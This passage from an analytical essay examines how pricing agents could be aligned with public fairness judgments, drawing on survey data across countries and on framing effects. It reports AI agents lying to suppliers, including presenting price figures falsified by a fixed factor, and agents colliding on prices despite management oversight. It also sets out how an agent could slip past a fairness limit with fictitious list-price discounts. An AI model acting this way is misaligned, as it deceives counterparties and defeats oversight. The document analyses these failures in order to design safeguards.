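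OpenAI tried something similar in its 2025 *Collective alignment* project, in which more than 1,000 people from different countries ranked possible replies to contentious questions. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that people mostly agreed with the document. It revised the Model Spec on some points where they didn't. These revisions affect what an agent does only if later training makes the agent follow them.

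The principles in these projects are too general to settle a price. The American participants emphasized objectivity and impartiality more than Anthropic's list did, but a store that charges every customer $20 for a shovel is impartial whether or not the price is fair. A firm could run the same exercise on pricing by asking a representative sample to propose and vote on statements such as "Do not raise the price of stock already on the shelf because of the weather". The firm could then train the model as before and test it on surveyed cases left out of the principles.

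Even a specific principle only covers the situations its writers had in mind. A plumber keeps no stock on a shelf, so the statement about shovels doesn't settle whether the plumber's agent may double the call-out fee during a freeze. The agent could read the principle narrowly and raise the fee, or read it as a ban on profiting from bad weather and hold the fee down even if the plumber has to pay overtime. Selecting statements for agreement also removes the hardest cases. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether a firm may keep its savings when costs fall, so a statement about this would probably not make the list, and the model would have to rely on its own judgment.

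### Training on rated cases

A developer can train the model on the cases themselves instead of on a summary of the judgments. The developer would write several thousand vignettes, have a random sample of people rate them, and adjust the model until it predicts the ratings or chooses the actions that people accept. Training on the share of people who object is better than training on the majority's verdict, which gives the same label to a price that 51 percent reject and a rent increase that 91 percent reject. With only that label, the model can't learn that the first case is a close call.

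No one seems to have trained a pricing agent like this, but Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did something close to it in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a small set of answers to economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. They calculated the answers from formulas instead of collecting them from people. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and the other learned to weigh its payoff against a moral test, based on Kant, of what would happen if everybody acted the same way.

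The models then set prices repeatedly in a market with two sellers. The benchmark is the competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more by changing its price while the other kept its price the same.

| Version of GPT-4o | Prompt that encourages collusion | Prompt that stresses competition |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra training | Close to the monopoly price | Modestly above the benchmark |
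| Self-interested | Moderately above the benchmark | At the benchmark |
| Moral | Above the benchmark, but the lowest of the three | Well below the benchmark |

The moral version charged the least under both prompts, and its prices varied least between them. This is encouraging for the general approach, because a small amount of training on abstract games carried over to pricing, which the games didn't cover. Lu and colleagues suggest that moral preferences may make agents compete more steadily.

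But the formula doesn't obviously lead to low prices. If a seller imagines the other seller doing the same as it does, both would earn most by charging the monopoly price, so a literal application of the test would favour a cartel unless it also counted the effect on customers. The model may have learned a looser lesson, such as that moral agents are generous, and applied that to its customers. If so, the attractive behaviour came from something the designers didn't put into the formula, and it's hard to predict what the model would do in a third kind of situation.

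Training on public ratings could go wrong in the same way. If most of the vignettes that mention a shortage also describe a price rise that people reject, the model might learn that raising prices in a shortage is always unfair, and then refuse to pass on the extra 30 cents that a grocer paid for lettuce. To prevent this, developers can include pairs of cases that differ in one fact, such as whether the wholesale price went up, and keep some pairs out of the training data for testing. This only works for facts that somebody thought to vary. Cases about shops and landlords won't teach a model how people would judge an agent that sells the same subscription to ten thousand customers, because each additional subscriber costs the firm almost nothing, so there is little cost to base the price on.

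Opus 5.5 may be an example of how narrow such lessons can be. It refused to collude about thirty times but kept lying to suppliers. One would expect this behavior if a developer had trained the model specifically against cartels, but that explanation is a guess, because Andon Labs can't see how Anthropic trained it.

### Checking prices with a separate model

A third approach leaves the pricing agent unchanged and adds a second model, with instructions that leave out profit, to check each price the agent proposes. The checker receives the proposed price, past prices and the invoices, compares them with the public's judgments, and then approves the price, rejects it or sends it to a person.

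The results of Li and colleagues are the best argument for this arrangement. If models often recognise misconduct when they review it separately, then a reviewer with no target to meet might catch the agent's misconduct. The results give reason to expect this but don't demonstrate it, because the experiment compared what models did with what they said afterwards and didn't give the reviewer the power to block anything. Oversight without that power didn't stop the agents in Vending-Bench Arena, which had a management address to write to and still went on fixing prices.

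Customers might welcome an AI that checks prices. In five studies, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*) found that people rate an AI more highly than a person for upholding moral rules set by others, and that they think an AI has no ulterior motives. This finding applies to a checker that enforces a clear rule, such as a price ceiling. A checker that has to decide whether a price exploits somebody is making its own moral decision, and Nyilasy and colleagues note that people generally resist leaving such decisions to AI.

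The checker should get its facts from the firm's records, not from the agent. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its previous distributor's prices. An agent that misleads a supplier this way could also falsely tell a checker that its shovels had cost $15. The checker also needs access to the agent's messages, because prices alone would not reveal refused refunds or emails between rivals.

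On unfamiliar cases, a checker has the same weaknesses as the model it is built on. If it resembles the models Liu and colleagues tested, it will react to the slightest inequality and reject a shovel at $15.25. The firm can correct for this by comparing the checker's decisions with public ratings of the same cases, but only for the kinds of cases the public has rated. For the plumber's call-out fee, it is safest if the checker recognises that it has no comparable case and asks a person. Models are not very reliable at noticing this, so the firm should also list in advance the kinds of transactions the surveys cover and automatically send everything else to a person.

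## Agreement and disagreement across countries, languages and social groups

A model trained on public ratings reflects the views of the people who gave them, and most of the surveys described so far took place in Canada and the United States. A firm that also sells in Zurich and Shenyang needs to know whether customers there would rate the same cases the same way.

### The 1986 questions in Switzerland and China

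In *A study of fairness judgments in China, Switzerland and Canada*, Gao (2009) put fourteen of the original Canadian questions to 202 people in Switzerland and 360 in northern China, half of them students. Gao replaced some products with more familiar ones. Few people in China buy snow shovels, for example, so the Chinese respondents judged a shop that raised the price of umbrellas from ¥15 to ¥20 during a heavy rainstorm. The table shows the percentage who called each action unfair.

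| What the firm did | Canada | Switzerland | China, non-students | China, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on a higher wholesale price for lettuce or cabbage | 21 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Raised a rent to cover higher costs | 25 | 22 | 22 | 24 |
| Raised a rent because the tenant had taken a job nearby | 91 | 92 | 63 | 80 |
| Raised prices because of a storm | 82 | 71 | 47 | 42 |
| Auctioned the last popular doll | 74 | 32 | 36 | 34 |
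| Kept the price of a table after costs fell | 47 | 23 | 30 | 43 |
| Cut wages by 5 percent while making money | 77 | 80 | 72 | 53 |
| Cut wages by 5 percent while losing money | 32 | 38 | 26 | 13 |
| Paid a replacement worker the new, lower going wage | 27 | 41 | 53 | 39 |

Most people in all three countries accepted firms passing on higher costs. At least 79 percent of every group accepted the higher vegetable price, and at least 75 percent accepted the rent increase. Every group also objected far less to a wage cut when the company was losing money. The part of dual entitlement that protects a firm's usual profit therefore seems to hold outside Canada.

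Support for the part that protects customers varied more. Most Canadians and Swiss objected to the storm price, but the Chinese non-students were almost evenly split. To test whether the choice of umbrellas explained this, Gao asked another 61 Chinese students about snow shovels. Of these, 49 percent called the increase unfair, compared with 42 percent of the students who judged umbrellas. The samples are too small to rule out a difference of about ten points between the two products. But 49 percent is well below the Canadian and Swiss figures, so the choice of product can't explain most of the gap.

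Swiss respondents judged the doll auction much as Chinese respondents did. Among the Swiss, 32 percent objected, compared with 74 percent of Canadians. Gao thinks the reason may have to do with auctions themselves but leaves the question open. One possibility is that people surveyed after 2005 were used to buying in online auctions, which did not exist when the Canadians were surveyed.

In Gao's samples, the Chinese students answered in 2006 and the Swiss in 2008, about two decades after the Canadians. In any comparison with the Canadian sample, a change over time could therefore look like a difference between countries. The comparison between Switzerland and China largely avoids this problem and still shows a gap of 24 points on the storm price and 29 on the tenant with a new job.

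The samples are weaker than the Canadian one. Gao approached Chinese non-students who were resting on shopping streets or travelling by train, and offered them small gifts such as a ballpoint pen. Most of the Swiss were passengers on trains to or from Zurich. Each question got roughly 90 to 105 answers per group, so the margin of error would be about ten percentage points even if Gao had chosen people at random.

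Gao attributes the Chinese leniency to culture, citing the national scores of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. China scores 80 on "power distance", the degree to which people accept that power is unequal, while Switzerland scores 34 and Canada 39. On this view, Chinese respondents were more willing to defer to a landlord or shop owner. But Switzerland and Canada differ by 42 points on the auction despite their similar scores. Wang, Rieger and colleagues (2023), in *Economic Individualism, Perceived Fairness, and Policy Preference*, also measured power distance among people in six countries and found no significant link with how fair they considered a price increase driven by demand.

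Although Chinese respondents were more lenient than Canadians about some other practices, more than half of the non-students objected when a shop hired a replacement worker at the lower going wage, about twice the Canadian share. Many of them may have thought the job should pay the old wage whoever did it.

Fewer Chinese non-students than Canadians objected when the table factory kept the savings from lower costs. This seems surprising because Chen, Bolton and colleagues found that people in collectivist cultures judge firms more harshly for keeping prices up. *Culture relationship norms and dual entitlement* (2018) traces such differences to a communal norm that firms should be benevolent. The results may conflict because Gao described a single fall in costs, whereas the later research concerned firms that raise prices when costs rise but don't cut them when costs fall.

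### Stricter publics in Israel and Iran

Americans were much more lenient than Israelis in the pandemic surveys by Snir and colleagues, although Gao's results could suggest that North Americans are unusually strict. The published overall share of Americans who rejected the price increases, 45.5 percent, can't be right, because the American shares average 53 percent across the three versions of the question and also across the five products. The Israeli average is 77 percent, so the overall gap is about 24 points, not the 32 that the paper implies.

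The gap between Americans and Israelis depended on the product. For hand sanitiser, 68 percent of Americans and 79 percent of Israelis found the increase unacceptable. For Dijon mustard, which was not in short supply, the figures were 40 and 78 percent. Americans tended to judge a price increase more harshly the more important the product was to them. Most Israelis objected even to the increase for mustard, although they rated its importance at only 1.6 out of 5 on average.

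Snir and colleagues say that the difference between the countries is small when they exclude mustard and chicken, the less important products. Their raw figures don't support this very well, because Israelis were still more likely to object to higher prices, by 19 points for face masks and 10 points for sanitiser. A better explanation for the difference may be that Israelis were already angry about prices. Prices in Israel are about 20 percent above the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the cost of cottage cheese set off mass protests there in 2011. Recruitment could also have contributed, since the Americans were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and nearly all the Israelis through social media forums.

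Habibi (1995), in *Popular Attitudes Toward Free Markets in Iran, the Former Soviet Union*, surveyed a random sample of Tehran's residents in 1994, using questions that other researchers had put to Americans and Soviet citizens a few years earlier. Iranians were more likely than Americans or Soviet citizens to think demand-driven price increases unfair, and they were the most supportive of price controls and rationing in a shortage. The three groups had similar views on profiteering and the importance of incentives.

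### When who answers matters more than where

One question Habibi repeated was whether it is fair for flower sellers to raise prices on a holiday, when demand is high. Wang and colleagues tabulate the percentage of people in earlier studies who said the increase was fair, and the differences within countries are larger than most differences between them.

| Country | General public | Students |
|---|---|---|
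| United States | 32 | 88 |
| Russia | 34 | 77 |
| China | no figure | 83 |
| Iran | 24 | no figure |

The American students were 56 percentage points more likely than the general American sample to call the increase fair, while the general samples in the United States and Russia were two points apart. The student surveys came out four years after the general ones, but a change in opinion probably explains little of the gap, because 33 percent of the general public in a 2016 Russian survey called the increase fair, almost the same as in 1991.

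The same table includes a second Chinese study, from 1998, but its printed figures are unusable because 78.5 percent "fair" and 36.3 percent "unfair" add up to more than 100 percent. The 36.3 percent figure also appears in the paper's table on government price limits, so it is probably a copying error.

Wang and colleagues then asked the flower question themselves in China, Taiwan, Japan, Vietnam, Germany and Estonia. Majorities in all six countries called the increase fair. After the researchers adjusted for age, religion, income and similar factors, acceptance was lowest in Germany and highest in Taiwan and China. Most of the roughly 3,600 respondents were university students, so the results mostly show what young, educated people think and are not enough to conclude that the public everywhere accepts demand-driven pricing.

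It isn't clear what makes students different. In the six-country data, being a student made no difference, but studying economics made people more accepting. Gao's Chinese students and non-students gave similar answers about umbrellas. Fewer students than non-students objected to a profitable firm cutting wages (53 percent against 72), but more objected to a landlord using a tenant's new job to raise the rent (80 percent against 63). Gao suggests that most students have no wage to lose, while rent is a large expense for them. If so, people are harsher on practices that could hurt them.

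*Interaction between culture, fairness and patriotism and its impact on individual preferences* (He-Ulbricht, 2025) provides more direct evidence of self-interest. Across four surveys in six countries, people named a higher appropriate price when a high price would benefit them. The bias was larger in Germany, Taiwan and China than in Vietnam, Estonia and Japan. A survey sample with many shopkeepers would therefore probably yield a looser limit for a pricing agent than a sample of their customers, even in the same town.

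Results on gender also depend on sample size. Gao found a significant difference between men and women in only one of 42 comparisons, fewer than the two or so expected by chance. But only about 45 men and 45 women answered each question, so a gap had to reach about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. In the much larger surveys by Snir and colleagues, women were 11 points more likely than men to call a price increase unfair, and Wang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction.

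The factors Wang and colleagues considered, including country, religion, sex and field of study, together explained only about 10 percent of the variation in answers to the flower question. The share of variation explained tends to be low for yes-or-no answers, but most of the disagreement still seems to be between people who share a country and a background.

A population's fairness judgments also don't show which laws it wants. About half of the Chinese and Vietnamese respondents thought the government should limit flower prices even if this caused a shortage, although most of them had called the price increase fair. Germans were the least likely to call it fair, but few of them wanted a limit.

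### Comparisons with other customers, and the language of the survey

Personalised pricing also raises the question of whose price a customer compares with her own. Bolton, Keh and Alba (2010), in *How do price fairness perceptions differ across culture?*, found that Chinese consumers care more than Americans about whether the other customer belongs to their own circle. Bolton and colleagues attribute this difference to "face", a person's standing in a social network, and to the shame of having paid more than a friend.

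A working-paper version, Bolton, Keh and Alba's *Culture and Marketplace Effects on Perceived Price Fairness* (2013), describes the experiments in more detail. In one, 334 Chinese and American students imagined buying a shirt and learning that a close friend or a stranger had paid about $10 more or $10 less for it. The Chinese students reacted much more strongly to the friend's price than to the stranger's, while the Americans reacted equally strongly to both. In a second experiment, with 255 students, the two customers were friends, one a regular at the shop and the other there for the first time. Chinese first-time customers didn't mind when a regular paid 20 percent less, but American first-time customers did.

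An agent that gives regular customers a lower price might therefore cause less resentment in Shanghai than in Chicago. But both publics thought that paying 20 percent more than another customer for the same product was less fair than paying 20 percent more than another shop charges. They differed again over negotiated prices. Bolton and colleagues had predicted that Americans would more readily excuse a price difference that came from haggling, because they seldom haggle over ordinary goods and would see the result as partly the customer's own doing. They expected haggling to excuse less in China, where it is normal. A firm whose agents bargain in both countries can't assume that a customer who accepted a worse deal will think it fair.

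The third experiment is the best evidence that ways of thinking, and not only market conditions, cause such differences. In it, 188 American students first looked at an advertisement for a travel website that showed either one person walking on a beach or a family holding hands. Those who saw the family then judged prices as the Chinese students had, caring about a friend's price and hardly at all about a stranger's. This suggests that a person's judgment of a price isn't fixed by nationality.

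The language of a survey can also change the answers. *Cultural Impact on Attitudes Towards Price Changes and Income Inequality Policy* (He-Ulbricht and Rieger, 2024) reports two surveys in Germany and Taiwan. Some people answered in Chinese and others in German or English. Those who answered in Chinese thought free-market pricing significantly fairer than the others did. In the second survey, they were also less willing to accept government price limits than those who answered in English.

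He-Ulbricht and Rieger interpret this as a cultural effect, because a language brings to mind the norms of the people who speak it. Translation is another possible cause, since the Chinese word for "fair" may set a lower standard than the English one. Gao had a second translator turn the Chinese questions back into English to check them, but this can't show that the two words set the same standard. Either way, part of the gap between Gao's Chinese and Canadian respondents may come from the language of the questionnaire. However, *Thinking in Chinese vs. Thinking in English* (Li, 2011) found that language made no difference in the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another.

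If a firm builds one value specification for its agent from a Chinese survey and another from an English one, a bilingual customer in Vancouver could get a different price by switching the language of the website.

### Agreement on the ranking and on the verdict

Two populations can agree about which actions are worse and still disagree about which are unacceptable. The populations in Gao's data agree strongly on the ranking. When the fourteen cases are ordered by how many people objected, the rank correlation (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) is 0.86 between Canada and Switzerland, 0.86 between Canada and the Chinese non-students, and 0.94 between Switzerland and the Chinese non-students. Part of this agreement comes from the choice of questions, because several are pairs that Kahneman and colleagues designed to get very different answers.

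There is less agreement on verdicts. A threshold of half would forbid six of the fourteen actions based on the Canadian answers, five based on the Swiss answers and four based on the Chinese non-students' answers. The three groups' verdicts match on ten actions and differ on the storm price, the doll auction, the lower wage for a replacement and a 10 percent wage cut when business stops growing. Similarly, in Snir and colleagues' results, Americans and Israelis ranked demand-driven and supply-driven price increases the same way, but only in Israel did a majority reject both.

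The ranking is enough for an agent that has to choose the less objectionable of two actions, such as passing on a cost increase or auctioning the last item. It could also save a firm some work in a new country, where the firm could ask people about only a few cases, estimate how strict they are overall, and use the shared ranking to predict their judgments of the rest. But this would have failed for the Swiss, who were about as strict as Canadians on rents and wages and much more lenient about the auction. The limit version of the proposal also needs verdicts, and countries differ on those.

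### Three policies for selling across borders

Suppose one agent sets prices for a chain that sells $15 snow shovels in Toronto, Zurich and Shenyang, and it snows heavily in all three cities on the same night. The objection rate is 82 percent in Toronto, 71 percent in Zurich and, if the Chinese non-students' answers about umbrellas also hold for shovels, 47 percent in Shenyang. The threshold is again half.

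The first policy is to follow the local majority. The agent keeps the price at $15 in Toronto and Zurich but may charge the equivalent of $20 in Shenyang. This would be easy to explain, because firms already follow different laws in different countries. But in Shenyang, 47 percent of 90 respondents is too close to an even split to show what the majority there thinks. Finding out would take a sample of around 1,000.

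The firm also has to specify which people count as the local population. If students count as a separate population, a flower shop on an American campus could raise its prices every Valentine's Day with the approval of 88 percent of them, while a shop across the road could not. An agent that could influence this choice would tend to pick whichever group lets it charge more. It is safer to use the adult population of the country where the customer takes delivery, because the agent can check which country that is but can't choose it.

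Under the second policy, the agent may do only what every population accepts. It holds the price at $15 in all three cities because Canadians and the Swiss object to raising it. This policy would forbid seven of Gao's fourteen actions, more than any one of the three populations rejects. The rule can only get stricter as the firm enters new countries. If the firm opened a shop in Tel Aviv, its agent could no longer raise the price of mustard in Ohio after factories closed, although most Americans accept that.

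Sampling error makes this worse. Suppose 45 percent of people in each of ten countries object to an action, so a majority in every country accepts it. If the firm surveys 100 people in each country, each sample has about a 13 percent chance of showing a majority against the action. The chance that at least one of the ten samples does is about 76 percent, so the agent would probably have to give up an action that no country's majority opposes.

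The third policy pools everyone into a single standard, so the result depends on how countries are weighted. If the three countries count equally, 67 percent object and the price stays at $15 everywhere. If each country counts in proportion to its population, China makes up almost 97 percent of the total, the objection rate falls to 48 percent, and the agent may charge $20 in Toronto even though 82 percent of Canadians object. Weighting by customers doesn't solve the problem, because the price in Toronto would then depend on how many customers the firm had in Shenyang. If it sold only in those two cities, the pooled result would change when Canadians fell below about 9 percent of its customers.

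Pooling is the hardest of the three to defend, because it can expose customers to prices that nearly everyone around them considers unfair. Requiring every population's consent is workable for a firm in two or three countries that wants one simple rule, but too restrictive for a firm in fifty. The local majority is probably the best general policy, if the firm sets a minimum sample for each country and doesn't let the agent use a more lenient local standard until a survey of that size supports it. Under this policy, the agent would charge $15 in all three cities on the night of the storm. It could charge more in Shenyang during a later storm if a survey of about 1,000 people there confirmed that most of them accept the higher price.

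## How the wording of a question changes the judgment

People's answers to a survey can change with its language, and also with its wording in the same language. A framing effect occurs when people judge the same case differently because it is described differently. Kahneman and colleagues reported three pairs of questions that seemed to show this effect. The worker or customer loses nearly the same amount of money in both versions of each pair, and a separate group of people judged each version.

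| What the firm did | Respondents | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Cut pay by 7 percent, with no inflation | 125 | 62% |
| Raised pay by 5 percent, with inflation of 12 percent | 129 | 22% |
| Raised a scarce car from list price to $200 above it | 130 | 71% |
| Ended a $200 discount on a scarce car and charged list price | 123 | 42% |
| Cut pay by 10 percent | 100 | 61% |
| Cancelled a yearly bonus of 10 percent | 98 | 20% |

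### Losses and missed gains

The company in the inflation questions is making a small profit in a recession, and many people want to work there. Suppose one of its workers earns $1,000 a week. The 7 percent cut leaves her with $930. The 5 percent raise gives her $1,050, but with prices up 12 percent, that buys what $937.50 did before. She is almost equally well off either way, yet nearly three times as many respondents objected to the cut as to the raise.

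Kahneman and colleagues' explanation is that people compare an outcome with a reference point, here the worker's current wage, and object more to a loss than to missing out on a gain of the same size. A wage of $930 is a loss compared with $1,000, while $1,050 looks like a gain even though it buys less than $1,000 did before inflation. People seem to see a bonus as something extra, so they see canceling it as withholding a gain.

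In the car question, some of the people told about the discount will have taken the list price as their reference, so they saw no loss. By a rough calculation, at least 41 percent did, assuming that those who used the discounted price objected at the same 71 percent rate as in the other version. If fewer had used the list price, more than 42 percent would have objected overall.

Careful thought doesn't seem to remove these effects. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) asked 360 Princeton students the inflation questions, and the students rated the cut 2.35 and the raise 2.79 on a four-point scale of fairness. The gap was no smaller among the half who had to give reasons for their answers, or among students who said they enjoy thinking hard.

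Wording made less difference to opinions of personalised pricing. In the first Dutch survey by Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, more than 80 percent of respondents found it unacceptable. When asked about a discount based on online behaviour, about 65 percent still did. The share was nearly the same whether the respondent or somebody else would get the discount.

In the second survey, people rated fifteen pricing practices. Only three were clearly popular, and all were discounts, given to loyalty-card holders, students and people buying five bottles of soda. But these practices differ from the unpopular ones in much more than wording. People disliked a market trader quoting poor-looking customers a lower price, even though that question didn't mention a higher price for anyone else.

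### Who profits, and why

Some changes to a question alter the facts as well as the description. Kahneman and colleagues added a sentence to the Cabbage Patch doll question saying that the proceeds of the auction would go to UNICEF. The share of respondents who called the auction unfair fell from 74 to 21 percent. The doll still went to whoever could pay most, so that can't have been the main objection. People seem to have minded the shop keeping the money, as dual entitlement would predict.

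*When Goliath sells to David* (Jauernig, Uhl and Pies, 2024) reports a result that dual entitlement doesn't predict. Participants each read one of two stories set in the coronavirus pandemic, when hospitals desperately needed staff and masks. In one, a hospital hires a caregiver at 30 percent above the customary wage because of increased demand. In the other, a hospital buys face masks from a wholesaler at 30 percent above the customary price for the same reason. The 491 participants who passed an attention check rated the fairness of the increase from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.41 for the caregiver's wage and 2.88 for the wholesaler's price.

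Jauernig and colleagues argue that people want the weaker side to benefit. They asked some participants whether a hospital is generally more powerful than a caregiver or a wholesaler. Agreement averaged 4.99 for the caregiver and 4.13 for the wholesaler, and participants who saw the hospital as more powerful also tended to think the increase was fairer. Distrust of sellers does not seem to explain the judgments, because participants thought of the caregiver as more of a seller than the wholesaler.

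Perceived power probably explains only a small part of the gap, though. In the caregiver story, a one-point increase in the hospital's perceived power went with a fairness rating about 0.46 points higher, and the link was weaker in the wholesaler story. Since perceived power differed by only 0.86 points between the stories, it would account for at most about 0.4 of the 2.5-point gap in fairness. Participants may also have thought that the caregiver deserved more for risking infection, which would count as a higher cost. Nothing in the wholesaler story suggests that the masks had become more expensive to supply.

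*Domain Specificity Of Fairness Judgments In Economic Transactions* (1997) found a similar double standard outside a pandemic. People judged certain actions unfair when a firm took them but fair when an individual did much the same. A second experiment suggested that they did so because they presume firms are larger, richer and more powerful. An agent trained on judgments about firms could therefore be too strict when it sells for a self-employed carpenter.

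Judgments of fairness also depend on the product. Retail Brew's *New study finds shoppers are sensitive to the moral cost of certain prices* (2025) describes research in which people thought it unfair to keep the price of eyeglasses the same after costs fell, because eyeglasses matter for people's well-being. They were less concerned about fairness for inessential goods. The original surveys asked about a table, so the nearly even split over whether a factory may keep the savings from lower costs might not apply to a pharmacy.

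### What buyers believe about costs

When a question doesn't give a firm's costs, respondents have to guess them and tend to guess badly. Bolton, Warlop and Alba (2003), in *Consumer Perceptions of Price (Un)Fairness*, found that people underestimate inflation, overlook many of a seller's costs and are too quick to attribute price differences to profit. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes ten experiments with 1,100 students and a telephone survey of 3,500 Florida residents. The Floridians thought grocery stores made a profit of about 27 percent, when the industry's own figure was 1 to 2 percent.

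The Floridians also considered an item of clothing that costs a department store $40. They guessed that the store would charge about $76 and thought that about $58 would be fair. When the researchers gave information about the store's labour and rent, the fair price rose to nearly $63, which closed only about $5 of the $18 gap between the fair price and the expected one. Disclosing costs may therefore improve customers' view of a store's prices less than the owner hopes.

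The type of cost matters too. Bolton and Alba found in *Price fairness* that people accept a price rise more readily when it corresponds closely to the cost increase behind it. More expensive steel might be a better excuse for raising the price of a shovel than higher rent on the shop. This would fit one of the Dutch results, in which Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius described a supermarket that charges more in a street where rents are very high. The share of people who firmly rejected this was 48 percentage points larger than the share who firmly accepted it. An agent that counts rent as a cost when it calculates its price ceiling may allow increases that customers resent.

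Mistaken beliefs about profit distort judgments based on dual entitlement less than they distort views of what a price should be, because the ceiling on a fair increase depends only on the change in costs. A respondent who thinks that grocers keep 27 cents of every dollar can still see that the grocer in the lettuce case gains nothing from the increase. But the question has to state the changes in both cost and price, because a vignette that gives only the price will mostly measure what people imagine about the seller.

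People can also judge the same price differently depending on how often they imagine paying it. In one experiment described by Knowledge at Wharton, fairness ratings fell when people considered several purchases instead of one. People could therefore rate a subscription as less fair if the question describes a year of payments instead of a single month.

### Seeing one case or two

Researchers could try to remove framing effects by showing each participant both versions of a case. LeBoeuf and Shafir did this with 292 students, using two problems that were not about prices. One was a choice between two programmes to fight a disease, described by either lives saved or lives lost, and the other was a vote between two candidates. The students saw the two versions of a problem 25 to 50 minutes apart. On the disease problem, 72 percent made the same choice both times, and on the election problem,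 62 percent did.

This looks like an improvement, but the wording still affected the students' first answers as much as before. Many then repeated their first choice, which might have been different if they had seen the other version first. A price survey done this way could also produce consistent answers that depend on the order of the questions. The shovel survey by Buccafusco and colleagues had a similar weakness, because people were more tolerant of a $20 price after considering a $50 one.

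The order of details within a vignette can also affect people's judgments. *First equals most important?* reports a web survey of 300 students in which strong order effects appeared only when the vignettes were fairly complex or the respondents were unsure of their views. A two-sentence vignette about shovels is probably too simple to have this problem. An agent's real cases are more complicated because they involve stock levels, invoices, delivery times and competitors' prices, so a survey about them should vary the order of these details.

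*On preferring A to B while also preferring B to A* argues that the judgment people reach after comparing two cases can be wrong. A direct comparison can make people give too much weight to a difference that hardly affects anyone's experience, and whoever chooses the comparison can steer the answer. The paper concludes that neither comparing cases nor judging them separately is reliable, and that the right choice depends on the purpose.

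Separate judgments suit the evidence version of the proposal, which only has to predict how shoppers will react. The case for using comparisons is stronger for the limit version. If an agent must give up profit because of a judgment, people should still hold that judgment after seeing the same case worded differently.

### Which effects are mistakes

In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) proposed asking respondents which differences between versions of a question matter. She gave 31 students both versions of nine problems, then showed them each pair side by side and asked whether the two situations should be treated the same. She calls it a true framing effect when people answer the two versions differently but agree that they should have answered them the same way. If they stand by the difference, she calls it a pseudo framing effect and concludes that psychologists were wrong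 to assume the versions were equivalent.

The disease problem showed a true framing effect, because 65 percent of the students answered its two versions differently but only 10 percent thought the versions should be treated differently. In another question, the students offered an average of $3.80 for a beer on a hot beach if it came from a fancy hotel and $2.90 if it came from a run-down grocery. Most of them thought the seller should make a difference.

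One of Frisch's pairs resembles the car questions. A petrol station either charges 5 cents a gallon extra for using a credit card or gives a 5-cent discount for cash, and the final prices are the same in both versions. The students' answers showed no framing effect, and none of them thought the versions should be treated differently. But Frisch asked how they would pay, not whether the price was fair, and 31 students are too few to support a firm conclusion.

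The wording of a question sometimes leads people to judge fairness in ways that are clearly mistaken. LeBoeuf and Shafir asked 173 students about a tax system in which families with fewer children pay more. One version described the difference as a benefit for having more children, and students tended to want a larger benefit for the poor than for the rich. The other version described the same difference as a surcharge for having fewer children, and nearly all wanted a smaller surcharge for the poor. No tax system can satisfy both wishes, because the benefit and the surcharge are the same amount.

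The choice of units can cause a similar problem. *Arbitrary Fairness in Reward and Punishments* (Evers, O'Donnell and Inbar, 2022) shows that people who want equal rewards for equal effort generally overlook that the result depends on the unit of measurement. People could also overlook this when they judge prices. If a shop adds $5 to the price of both a $15 shovel and a $50 one, the increases are equal in dollars but differ in percentage terms, at 33 and 10 percent.

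The three pairs from 1986 are harder to classify because each differs in substance as well as form, though Kahneman and colleagues present them as cases where form appears to outweigh substance. In the car pair, the customer pays $200 above list price in one version and list price in the other, which matters to anyone who thinks the list price is about what the car is worth. In the bonus pair, business had stopped growing, and bonuses often depend on how well a firm is doing, although the question doesn't say that this one did.

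The answers to the inflation questions are the most likely to be mistaken, because a wage normally matters for what it buys. But a worker whose mortgage payment is fixed in dollars can pay it more easily from $1,050 than from $930. Frisch's side-by-side test could show whether respondents had such reasons in mind or would change their answers, but she didn't include these questions.

The charity auction is a much simpler case because who gets the money matters by almost any moral standard, so an agent should take it into account.

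People disagree most about the caregiver and the wholesaler. Jauernig and colleagues call the double standard an inconsistency that makes such judgments a doubtful basis for policy, at least until someone shows that the difference is morally valid. A defender of the double standard could reply that wanting the weaker side to benefit is a moral principle.

Both could be partly right, because the principle may be sound while people are wrong about who is weak. Jauernig and colleagues cite the German discounter Aldi, which looks powerful beside a poor customer but faces strong competition from other discounters. Better information should change people's minds if they object to Aldi's prices because they think its customers have nowhere else to go, but it won't if they object simply because Aldi is large.

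People can also ignore a difference that arguably should matter. In the Dutch survey, people objected about equally to a shop charging more for umbrellas in the rain, whether or not it was nearly sold out. Economists would see an important difference, because a higher price helps ration the last few umbrellas but only increases the seller's profit when there are plenty.

### How an agent could use the discount answers

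Framing effects are a practical problem for any agent that learns its limits from survey answers. Suppose the hardware shop's agent may take an action only if a model trained on these surveys predicts that fewer than half of people would reject it. The agent then may not simply raise the price from $15 to $20 on the night of the storm.

But in October, weeks before any snow, the agent can change the label to read "List price $20, now $15". Customers pay the same as before, so they have no reason to complain. On the night of the storm, the agent ends the discount and charges $20, the same price customers would have paid under the forbidden increase. A model that has learned from the car questions may predict that about 42 percent of people will object, which would put the new price within the limit.

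The agent can find this method without setting out to deceive anybody, by trying different list prices and keeping those that lead to more profit, since a list price that nobody pays costs the shop nothing. An agent that hires delivery drivers could do the same with pay. If it offers $20 an hour plus a $2 bonus instead of $22, it can later cancel the bonus with much less objection than a pay cut would cause.

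Calling a price a discount wouldn't always make it acceptable. About 65 percent of the Dutch respondents rejected discounts based on online behaviour, so a model trained on their answers should still forbid them. The agent would do better to present the lower price as a reward for holding a loyalty card, which 44 percent found acceptable or very acceptable and 12 percent unacceptable or very unacceptable.

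The simplest protection is to base the reference price on what customers have actually paid, whatever the label says. If the shop sold all its recent shovels for $15, the reference price is $15. If it sold 200 for $20 and then cut the price to $15 for a week, the reference price is $20, and the shop may end the discount. The calculation should count shovels sold rather than days on display. Otherwise, the agent could set a $20 reference price by listing shovels at $20 all summer, when almost nobody buys one.

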